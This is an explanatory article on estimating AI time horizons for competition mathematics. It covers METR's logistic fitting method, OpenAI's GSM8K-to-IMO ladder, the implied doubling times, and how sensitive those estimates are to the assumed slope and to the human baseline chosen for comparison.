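# Time horizon estimates for AI on competition mathematics problems

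## What a time horizon is and how it is calculated

A time horizon measures how capable an AI system is in terms of human working time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Researchers adopted the measure because scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks, are hard to compare. A score of 60% on one benchmark has no known relation to 60% on another. Benchmarks also reach saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them, within a few years of release and sometimes within months. Unlike percentages, time horizons can be compared from one benchmark to the next.

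In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading general AI by the length of the tasks at which it outperforms human experts. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, turned the idea into a measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is the same measure at 80% success, and it is always shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues timed professionals on 170 software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

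Contest mathematics suits the measure well. The problems are short and self-contained, the answers are checkable, and thousands of people attempt them against the clock. Six contests and problem sets recur in the estimates:

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in five levels of difficulty, each with a short final answer.
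- The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students fifteen problems in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- The United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) takes the best few hundred of those students and asks them for written proofs of six problems over two days.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the same form, six proof problems over two days, for national teams of up to six.
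- Project Euler is a website with hundreds of problems that call for both mathematics and a computer program. It sets no time limit, and the answer is usually a single number.

### How to read the number

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one pass what a person writes in several.

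A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may still fail some shorter tasks, and its chance of success can differ widely between two-hour tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore largely reflects a mixture of tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, adds that some kinds of work are worth delegating to a machine only if it succeeds more than 98% of the time, so a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean that every task shorter than X hours should be delegated.

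The times for separate problems also don't add up to a longer horizon. Under METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. An AIME paper lasts three hours but consists of fifteen independent problems, with an average of twelve minutes each, so a model that answers all of them has not shown a three-hour horizon.

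Finally, a time horizon depends on whose completion times are used as the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix real problems in METR's code and compared their times with those of the people who maintain it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the repairs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. The same problem arises in mathematics, where an olympiad medallist and an ordinary graduate may need very different times for the same geometry problem. A horizon reported without its baseline can be too high or too low by a large factor.

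### The curve

Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as human solving time grows:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, t is the human solving time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which matches the definition of the horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, p depends on the ratio of t to h, so going from 5 to 10 minutes has the same effect on the odds of success as going from 5 to 10 hours. Each doubling of t multiplies those odds by e^(−β), so a large β means a sharp boundary between what the model can and can't do.

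The formula comes from item response theory, a statistical framework used in many school examinations. Examiners use it to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the answers alone. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take to solve it. This leaves only the AI's ability to estimate, which can be expressed in minutes.

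Changing the base of the logarithm changes the numerical value of β but not the curve. The 2025 paper writes "log" without specifying a base. It reports 80% horizons that are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69 in base 2, or between about 0.77 and 1.0 in natural logarithms. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, gives the 80% horizon as h times one quarter to the power 1/β, which holds only for natural logarithms. All slopes here are in base 2, and multiplying them by about 1.44 converts them to natural logarithms.

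Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, near the middle of that range.

| Human solving time | Distance from the horizon | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | two doublings below | 77% |
| 30 minutes | one doubling below | 65% |
| 60 minutes | at the horizon | 50% |
| 120 minutes | one doubling above | 35% |
| 240 minutes | two doublings above | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, we set p to 0.8, so the quantity inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes. Using the natural-logarithm formula with a slope of 0.6 would wrongly give 6 minutes. The model's success rate falls gradually as problems get longer, from about 77% on 15-minute problems to about 23% on four-hour ones.

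Where a test allows lucky guesses, the curve needs a floor. If a blind guess is right with probability g, the chance of success becomes

$$p = g + (1-g)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

An AIME answer is one of a thousand whole numbers, so g is 1/1000. The correction is tiny for a capable model, because at a slope of 0.6 the uncorrected curve drops below 1/1000 only for problems nearly 3,000 times as long as the horizon. It matters more for weak models, where one lucky answer on a hard problem would otherwise count as a sign of skill. The chance of a correct guess is much higher on multiple-choice questions, and it is 25% for some of the shortest tasks in the study by Kwa and colleagues. They still left out the correction because it affected only GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models they measured.

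### Fitting the curve to results

If researchers know which problems a model solved and which it failed, they can estimate h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. For example, suppose a model solves a 15-minute problem and fails a 240-minute one, and β is fixed at 0.6. With h at 60 minutes, the success and the failure each have a 77% chance, so their joint probability is about 0.59. With h at 30 or 120 minutes, the joint probability is 0.55, and 60 minutes is the best estimate. But two results can't determine both h and β, because the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, and in the limit any horizon between 15 and 240 minutes fits perfectly. Estimating both requires many problems with a wide range of solving times, including some hard problems the model solved and some easy ones it failed.

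METR follows this procedure for its software estimates, with each model attempting each task several times, typically eight. A task from a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of one over the square root of n, so that a large family can't dominate the result. To measure how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks, METR redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random thousands of times and repeats the fit each time. The resulting intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

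Fits become sensitive to small changes in the data when a model solves nearly all the tasks, because few failures remain to determine the upper part of the curve. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on its list in March 2026, by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR's own software had a related fault until that month, a penalty on steep slopes that slightly flattened all the curves. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The logistic shape is also a choice, and an exponential curve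 is one alternative for the Project Euler data. When METR tried other reasonable curves on Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

Developers often report only a total score on a math contest, such as 12 out of 15, without results for each problem. One can then assume a value for β and find the h at which the predicted chances of solving each problem add up to the total score. The sum always rises with h, so at most one h fits. Suppose a test has three problems of 15, 60 and 240 minutes, and a model solves two of them. At β = 0.6 and h = 60 minutes, the predicted chances are 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23, which add up to 1.5, too low. At h = 240 minutes they add up to about 2.2, too high. At h = 160 minutes they add up to 2.0, so the estimated time horizon is 160 minutes.

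The estimate depends heavily on the assumed slope. With β at 1.2 the same score gives about 125 minutes, and with β at 0.3 it gives about 325. The choice of slope stops mattering only when the score is near the middle of the range. For example, a score of 1.5 out of 3 gives 60 minutes on this test whatever the slope. A perfect score gives no estimate because the predicted sum approaches 3 as h grows but never reaches it, so one can report only that the horizon lies beyond the test's range.

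### Human solving time and failed attempts

Every fit relies on rough human solving times, which it treats as exact. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of those who solved the task, or an expert's estimate if nobody did. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n solving times, and it keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4.

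Counting only successful people also creates a bias, because it ignores how many people fail. Suppose that two contest problems each take their solvers 30 minutes, but 90% of contestants solve one and only 10% solve the other. Solving time alone would rate the two problems as equally hard. Success-adjusted time corrects this by dividing the solving time by the share of people who succeed. The easier problem then counts as 30/0.9, or about 33 minutes, and the harder one as 30/0.1, or 300 minutes. The second figure can be read as the total human work per solution. If ten people each spend half an hour and one of them succeeds, the group has spent 300 minutes to produce one solution.

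Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for their software tasks because their pay scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on, and because many failures had causes that don't apply to machines, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. They concede that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are and so understates the models' horizons. Olympiad contestants have a strong incentive to keep trying, so their failures are better evidence of difficulty. The adjustment still assumes that people who fail spend as long as people who succeed. It also depends on who entered, since a problem that 90% of a national field fails may have a much lower failure rate at the IMO, and it assigns no finite time to a problem that nobody solved.

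### When the measure applies

The calculation assumes that the time people need for a problem predicts how hard the problem is for the model. This holds on average for METR's software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Individual tasks deviate much more from this trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates each task's difficulty separately from its length and finds that a sizeable share of the tasks are as hard for the models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

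This scatter has little effect on 50% horizons but a large effect on 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR's paper put the 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gives 0.8 minutes as the length at which a randomly chosen task has an 80% chance of success. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model of the same kind gives recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the gap came from tasks whose length was only estimated, which add noise that the reanalysis treats as real differences in difficulty. Because competent analysts disagree this much on the same data, 80% horizons deserve less trust than 50% horizons.

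The condition fails in some domains. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid, and price should rise with the hours a programmer needs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it, and METR has no explanation. The formula would still produce an h for such a set, but it would be meaningless.

A low slope, β, is a sign that the horizon is unreliable. METR excludes a benchmark when more than half of the models have a β below 0.25. At that value, a model with a 60-minute horizon solves 73% of the problems that take a person just under four minutes and 27% of those that take sixteen hours. Human time then barely predicts how hard a problem is for the model, and a small error in the scores moves the horizon by hours. A low slope can also come from bad time estimates, because noise in t flattens the curve even where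 the true relation is steep.

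## OpenAI's ladder from school problems to the olympiad

In July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO. He placed the result on a scale of what he called "reasoning time horizon". By his estimate, top humans need about 0.1 minute for a GSM8K problem, 1 minute for a MATH problem, 10 minutes for an AIME problem and 100 minutes for an IMO problem. Each type of problem takes about ten times as long as the one before it, and language models had mastered them in that order.

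His colleague Noam Brown stressed how quickly this had happened. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Brown, who wrote that AI labs still reported GSM8K scores with their new models in 2024 and that models had since saturated MATH and then AIME. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown added that MATH was the standard test only briefly, and he put the USAMO between AIME and the IMO.

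Brown also said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, thought for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes and the olympiad model for hours. These are running times, unlike Wei's figures. The podcast's host mixed the two up when she said that models could reason for a tenth of a minute a year earlier and could now reason for a hundred minutes. The two kinds of time happen to be close at the IMO because OpenAI gave its model the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the contestants.

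### Where the four figures come from

The two upper figures come from contest rules. The time limit set by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives 12 minutes per AIME problem (180/15). The International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations* (2025) set three problems a day and allow four and a half hours to solve them, or 90 minutes each (270/3). Rounding 12 and 90 to the nearest power of ten gives Wei's 10 and 100. Wei did the same division in a Scientific American interview, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and gave about 10 minutes for AIME and 90 for the IMO. USAMO problems would also get 90 minutes each, so adding the USAMO to the list, as Brown did, doesn't add a new length.

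Contestants may need less or more time than an exam allows. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison also quotes, said that IMO competitors *spend* an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, but they don't solve every problem in that time. Only five of the 630 contestants in 2025 had a perfect score, so nearly everyone else spent part of the nine hours on problems they didn't fully solve. The success-adjusted time for the average IMO problem would therefore be longer than 90 minutes.

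MATH has no time limit because its problems come from many competitions. The closest thing to a measurement of how long they take is a small trial by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They gave six university students an hour for 20 randomly chosen problems, or 3 minutes each. A three-time IMO gold medallist got 18 right and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. Someone that good might average one minute per problem if they didn't have to do every calculation by hand, but the trial doesn't show that, so Wei's one-minute figure is a judgement.

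The 0.1-minute figure for GSM8K is also a judgement, and a less secure one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, say that the problems take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. One of their examples, about how many cans of soda are left after a party, is 50 words long. Reading it in six seconds means reading 500 words a minute, about twice the speed of an ordinary adult, with no time left for the arithmetic. Wei himself gave a shorter time to Scientific American, saying that someone very good at mathematics needs "a second or two" to read and solve such a problem, compared with the six seconds in his announcement.

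### The implied doubling time

An increase from 0.1 minute to 100 minutes is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Wei gave no dates for when AI reached each test, so the estimated doubling time depends on what counts as reaching one.

One option is to date each benchmark by the first published score above half, which is the closest analogue to a 50% horizon. GSM8K reached that point in October 2021. The system that Cobbe and colleagues built wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem and submitted the one that a second model, the verifier, rated most likely to be correct. OpenAI reported that it scored 55% on a set of problems on which a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. On MATH, the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022. AIME followed in September 2024, when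 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 and reported that it averaged 74% on the 2024 exams with one attempt per problem, against 12% for the older GPT-4o.

| Test | Wei's figure | Time per problem from a published limit | First score above half by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1 minute | none | 55%, October 2021 |
| MATH | 1 minute | 3 minutes, in the trial with six students | 50.3%, June 2022 |
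| AIME | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 74%, September 2024 |
| IMO | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 5 of 6 problems, July 2025 |

Based on these dates, the ten doublings took 45 months, or about 4.5 months each, but the pace varied widely. Each step up the ladder is a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. The step from GSM8K to MATH took 8 months (2.4 months per doubling), the step from MATH to AIME took 27 months (8.1 months per doubling), and the step from AIME to the IMO took 10 months (3.0 months per doubling).

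Brown's account suggests a later start, since he dates OpenAI's progress from the time when GSM8K was still a standard test. By the end of 2023, even small models scored well on GSM8K. In *TinyGSM* (2023), training on synthetic problems raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier took small models past 80%. Counting from December 2023 leaves 19 months for the same ten doublings, or 1.9 months each. December 2023 is a late starting point, though, because larger models had passed 80% earlier. Starting from the podcast host's "a year ago" would give a doubling time of 1.2 months.

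The end date is also debatable. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, points out that AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had already solved four of the six problems of the 2024 IMO. If specialised systems count, AI reached the olympiad in July 2024, two months before a language model passed half on AIME. The full climb from October 2021 then took 33 months, or 3.3 months per doubling, and the last step, from AIME to the olympiad, has a negative duration.

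Changing the assumed problem lengths affects the doubling time somewhat less. Suppose the period still runs from October 2021 to July 2025, but a GSM8K problem takes 1.5 seconds, in line with Wei's interview, and an IMO problem takes 90 minutes. The lengths then differ by a factor of 3,600, or nearly twelve doublings, and the doubling time falls to 3.8 months. If a GSM8K problem takes 30 seconds, which is more plausible for an ordinary adult, the factor is only 180 and the doubling time rises to 6 months.

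So the ladder is consistent with doubling times from about two months to about six, a range that makes a large difference when extrapolating. Wei told Sequoia Capital that a piece of research mathematics takes the same gifted people, as adults, around 1,500 hours. That is 1,000 times the 90 minutes of an IMO problem, or about ten more doublings. At 1.9 months per doubling, models would reach that length in early 2027, and at 4.5 months in the spring of 2029. Wei called the remaining distance humbling and offered no date.

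Extrapolations on these tests have a poor record. Cobbe and colleagues estimated in 2021 that without a verifier a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they trained. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Both teams assumed that methods would stay the same, which turned out to be wrong. Wei forecast in 2021 that models would reach 30% on MATH by July 2025, but they passed 90% in 2024.

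### Weaknesses of the ladder

Wei's rungs are tests that models had largely mastered, so they are not 50% horizons in METR's sense. *openai GPT o1* (2024), a blog summary of OpenAI's figures, lists 94.8% for o1 on MATH, against 60.3% for GPT-4o. If every MATH problem took a top human one minute, a score of 94.8% on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 would put the 50% horizon 4.8 doublings higher, at about 29 minutes. With a slope of 1.2, it would be about 5 minutes. A model that has mastered one-minute problems can therefore have a horizon well above one minute, but how far above depends on the slope as well as the score.

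Mastery is also harder to date than a crossing. On the 2024 AIME, o1's score rose from 74% to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and its best reported figure was 93%. Whether o1 had mastered AIME in September 2024 depends on how many attempts one allows. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that MATH and GSM8K no longer separated the best models. Dating mastery of both tests by that remark would put them in the same month, implying that the factor of ten between them took no time.

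Nor do my first-above-half dates fix this completely, because the scores behind them differ.

The 55% score on GSM8K is just above the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon, while five out of six at the IMO is 83%. Assuming a slope of 0.6 and equally long problems within each test, accounting for this difference adds more than two doublings to the growth in time horizon and shortens the estimated doubling time from 4.5 months to 3.7.

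Another difficulty is that the estimates depend on whose time is measured. Wei's scale uses "top humans", whereas METR timed skilled professionals. Of the six students in the MATH trial, one who disliked mathematics solved 8 of the 20 problems and the gold medallist solved 18. If both used the full hour, they spent 7.5 and 3.3 minutes per solved problem, both well above Wei's one minute.

If a different baseline made every test longer by the same factor, all the horizons would rise and the doubling time would stay the same. But the factor almost certainly grows with difficulty. An ordinary adult takes longer than an olympiad medallist to solve a school word problem, but might never solve an IMO problem. Brown, who majored in mathematics, told Sequoia Capital that the model's proofs were beyond his ability to understand. The ladder's reference person also changes as the problems get harder.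 The AIME's 12 minutes come from a time limit set for everyone who qualifies, including at least the top 5% of scorers on the AMC 12, one of the two feeder exams, and a top human would need less time.

Dividing the AIME's three hours evenly gives every problem 12 minutes, from the easiest to the hardest. The problems generally get harder through the paper, and Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* puts the first few at the level of the AMC 12. On a ten-point difficulty scale, Epoch AI rates the first three AIME problems at 2 and the last two at 6. It found that publicly available models in 2025 solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, while the best, GPT-5, solved 69% of those rated 6. The 12-minute average doesn't show this drop, and METR divides the three hours unevenly for its own AIME estimates.

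The spread is wider at the IMO. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems for hardness. By the ratings Epoch AI cites, the five problems the models solved in 2025 ranged from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Wei said he doubted he could solve the sixth given months and a big hint, yet dividing the exam time evenly among the problems makes it a 90-minute problem. If a contestant on the second day spent 50 minutes on each of the two easier problems and the remaining 170 on the sixth, the model's two successes that day would be on 50-minute problems.

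MATH varies the most in difficulty of the four tests. Its easiest problems resemble the opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school students, and its hardest include problems from AIME. Wei's scale therefore assigns some of the same problems one minute as part of MATH and ten minutes as part of AIME.

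## METR's estimates for MATH and AIME

Wei's ladder gives every problem in a test the same length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, written by Thomas Kwa in July 2025, lets problem lengths vary within a test. Kwa wanted to find out whether time horizons on other kinds of work resemble those on software. He took nine existing benchmarks with public scores, including MATH and a set of practice AIME exams, estimated how long a person would need for the tasks in each, and fitted the logistic curve to the models' results.

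For MATH, Kwa measured how long people took to solve the problems but had only each model's total score. For AIME, he had the models' results on each problem but assumed the human times instead of measuring them.

### MATH: one person with a timer

Kwa built a simple app to time himself on problems from the MATH training set. He used no calculator, in line with contest rules, and kept going until he had four examples at each of the five difficulty levels. He got 24 of 28 problems right.

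He then fitted a lognormal distribution to the times at each level. Under this distribution, a problem is as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. He used the fitted curves to represent the thousands of problems he didn't attempt. Next he adjusted the times at each level for his success rate there. That rate was 86% over all 28 problems, so the adjustment adds about 17% on average.

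Kwa took the models' scores from a public leaderboard, excluding any model that used code or other tools. He converted these total scores into horizons with β set to 0.6, its average on METR's software tasks.

The closest comparison is the one-hour trial by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which six students also worked by hand and scored 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 out of 20. If every student used the full hour, they took 360 minutes in total to produce 86 correct answers, or about 4.2 minutes per correct answer. Kwa's score of 86% falls between the student who scored 15 and the two who scored 18. One of those two had attended the USAMO several times, and Kwa took the USAMO or its junior version three times in high school.

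Kwa's timings are more useful than the trial for estimating a horizon because they show how solving time grows from level to level, but there are very few of them. If solving times within a level typically differ from the median by a factor of 2, four timings estimate that median only to within a factor of about 2 in either direction.

Hendrycks and colleagues graded difficulty separately within each of MATH's seven subjects, which range from prealgebra to precalculus, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be much easier than one in intermediate algebra. With five levels per subject, there are 35 combinations, more than the number of problems Kwa attempted. One person's times also can't show how much people differ, and they differed a lot in the trial.

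The assumed slope, β, matters more than any of this because the best models score near the top on MATH. If every problem takes equally long, doubling β from 0.6 to 1.2 shortens o1's horizon more than fivefold. METR says it would like to collect problem-by-problem results on MATH, so its choice of 0.6 was a guess carried over from software.

### AIME: assumed times and assumed success rates

Kwa, who had sat the AIME four times, estimated how long a test-taker should allow for each question. He assumed that the times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and that the longest is five times the shortest, so each question takes about 12% longer than the one before it. If the fifteen times add up to the exam's 180 minutes, they run from about 4.8 minutes for question 1 to about 23.8 minutes for question 15.

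He then divided each time by the chance that a reference contestant gets the question right. This contestant scores about 10 out of 15, which METR describes as roughly the top 250 in the United States. The contestant's chance of success falls from 0.98 on question 1 to 0.10 on question 15. These rates come from an assumption about question difficulty in the style of item response theory, not from exam results.

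METR gives only the two end values. If difficulty rises in equal steps between them on the logistic scale, the values for the questions are as follows.

| Question | Time on the exam | Chance of success | Success-adjusted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 minutes | 98% | 4.9 minutes |
| 4 | 6.7 minutes | 93% | 7.2 minutes |
| 8 | 10.6 minutes | 70% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 13.4 minutes | 49% | 27 minutes |
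| 12 | 16.8 minutes | 29% | 58 minutes |
| 14 | 21.2 minutes | 15% | 145 minutes |
| 15 | 23.8 minutes | 10% | 238 minutes |

The chances of solving each of the fifteen questions add up to 9.3, close to the score of 10 that Kwa had in mind. Question 15 is treated as taking almost four hours, which is almost an hour longer than the whole exam.

The adjustment also widens the spread of question times. The last question takes 5 times as long as the first on the exam (2.3 doublings), but 49 times as long after the adjustment (5.6 doublings). Measured in doublings, more than half of the range over which METR measures AIME horizons therefore comes from the assumed success rates.

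The models' results came from Epoch AI, which tested the models on mock exams from OTIS (Olympiad Training for Individual Study), a programme run by Evan Chen. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes a set of 45 problems from three exams in the AIME's format, one from 2024 and two from 2025. Three problems include a diagram, which Epoch AI supplied as drawing code so that models without vision could attempt them.

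These results show which problems each model solved, so Kwa could estimate the horizon and the slope together. METR found that the slope on these exams was about the same for weak and strong models, which is some evidence that the assumed times reflect real difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the slope flattened as models neared a perfect score, and the horizon became much less informative.

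### What METR found

METR puts the time horizons of leading models on MATH, the mock AIME and the main software and science benchmarks at 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. The study's conclusion gives a range of 30 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons on the mock AIME doubled about every three months, compared with about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, the slowest domain in the study.

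To calculate a doubling time, METR keeps only models that set a new record and fits a line made of straight segments to their horizons. It then measures how long that line takes to rise from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the benchmark's task lengths. For the AIME times above, that range spans up to 5.6 doublings, or about 17 months at three months per doubling.

Before the full study, Kwa posted preliminary results that showed faster growth. He wrote that horizons on math contests had risen about 50-fold in a year, which means a doubling about every 2.1 months. A three-month doubling time would give only a 16-fold rise. For the later version, he used Epoch AI's results on individual problems and adjusted for human success rates, which brought AIME closer to the other domains.

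To check how much the missing detail matters, he also collected total scores on other AIME benchmarks, set the slope β to 0.6, and compared the resulting trend with the one from Epoch AI's mock exams. The total scores gave faster growth, which METR attributes mainly to missing data for early 2024 models. On the software tasks, the total-score method's estimates were within a factor of 2 of the full method's, and usually within 25%. The total-score method did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6 and the method overstated the horizons of the best models.

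The rapid growth on AIME may also depend on how long its questions take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's software horizons on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

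All fifteen AIME questions take between 2 and 30 minutes on the exam, and ten of them stay in that range after the success adjustment. Nobody has shown that difficulty for models is also nearly flat across this range in mathematics. If it is, the three-month doubling time is partly due to models moving quickly through this range, and growth should slow on longer problems.

### How far the estimates reach

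The longest AIME question takes contestants about 24 minutes on the exam, but question 15 counts as 238 minutes in the estimates. Without that figure, a 200-minute horizon would fall outside the test's range.

Small differences in the score cause large differences in the horizon near the top of the score range. The table shows the horizons from applying METR's total-score method to the fifteen success-adjusted times, once with the assumed slope of 0.6 and once with a slope twice as steep.

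| Score out of 15 | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 55 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 | 2 hours 28 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 13 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| 14 | 13 hours | 4 hours 25 minutes |

At a score of 14 out of 15, the choice of slope (β) changes the estimated horizon by a factor of three. With β at 0.6, one correct answer makes the difference between an estimate of under 5 hours and one of 13 hours. METR warns that the total-score method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and that many of its horizon estimates extrapolate beyond the task lengths in the data.

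*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that runs models on new contests soon after they take place. On the two AIME exams of February 2025, o3-mini, an OpenAI model released a few days earlier, averaged 86.7% at its high reasoning setting, or 13 out of 15. That gives a horizon of 4 hours 48 minutes with β at 0.6. But the score comes from only four attempts at each of 30 problems. If we treat those 120 attempts as independent, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way, and the horizon could be from about 2.5 to 12 hours.

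The older GPT-4o scored 11.7% on the same exams. The same calculation gives it a horizon of 1.4 minutes, well below the length of the easiest question, and implies that horizons grew about 200-fold from GPT-4o to o3-mini in less than nine months. With β at 1.2, the growth is only about 40-fold. An assumed slope that is too low therefore exaggerates growth because it underestimates short horizons and overestimates long ones. This could account for some of the gap that METR found between total scores and problem-by-problem results.

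*MathArena* reports that the top 1% of contestants scored 84.4% on the 2025 AIME. The calculation used for the models gives these contestants a time horizon of about 3 hours 45 minutes, longer than the three hours they had for all fifteen questions. This result makes sense only if an hour on this scale means an hour of work by Kwa's weaker reference person, including failed attempts.

### A stronger or weaker reference person

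METR acknowledges that the task lengths would be shorter if it measured against top AIME scorers. It chose a contestant who scores 10 out of 15 to keep the baseline roughly consistent with those for MATH and the software tasks. That score is still far above the historical median, which Vals AI, which also tests models on the AIME, puts at 4 to 6.

The table shows how much the choice of person matters when only their ability changes and the exam times and steps in difficulty stay the same. The first person solves every question and uses the full three hours, so the adjustment has no effect. The horizon is for a model that scores 13 out of 15, with β at 0.6. The last column rescales METR's three-month doubling time to the new range of question lengths, assuming models took the same 17 months to get from the easiest question to the hardest.

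| Reference person's score | Question 15 counts as | Model's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | about 7 months |
| 9.3 | 4 hours | 4 hours 48 minutes | about 3 months |
| 7 | 10 hours | 9.6 hours | about 2.4 months |
| 5 | 27 hours | 22.5 hours | about 2 months |

The same 13 correct answers can therefore mean a horizon of less than two hours or of nearly a day, depending on the person used for comparison. The doubling time also changes by a factor of more than three, because choosing a weaker person increases the solving times for hard questions far more than for easy ones. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the three-month figure depends heavily on the human baseline as well as on the models. Comparing the same AI results with the best contestants should give a doubling time closer to seven months.

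The assumption about exam times also matters, but less. The strongest contestants probably don't need the full three hours, which would further shorten the time estimate for every question.

### The mock exams are harder than the AIME

Kwa's reference person scores 10 on a real AIME, but the models took the OTIS mock exams, which according to OTIS are usually harder by 2 to 4 problems. Chen (2024) estimated in *OTIS Mock AIME 2024 Report* that the 2024 mock was about 2.5 problems harder than an average AIME, because he preferred interesting problems to a faithful imitation. One of the two 2025 mocks was meant to be closer to the real AIME.

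Someone who scores 10 on the real exam might then score about 7 on a typical mock. In the table above, the horizon doubles from the second row to the third. METR's mock AIME horizons are therefore probably too short for the person METR says it has in mind, which counts against the view that its assumptions overstate the models' abilities.

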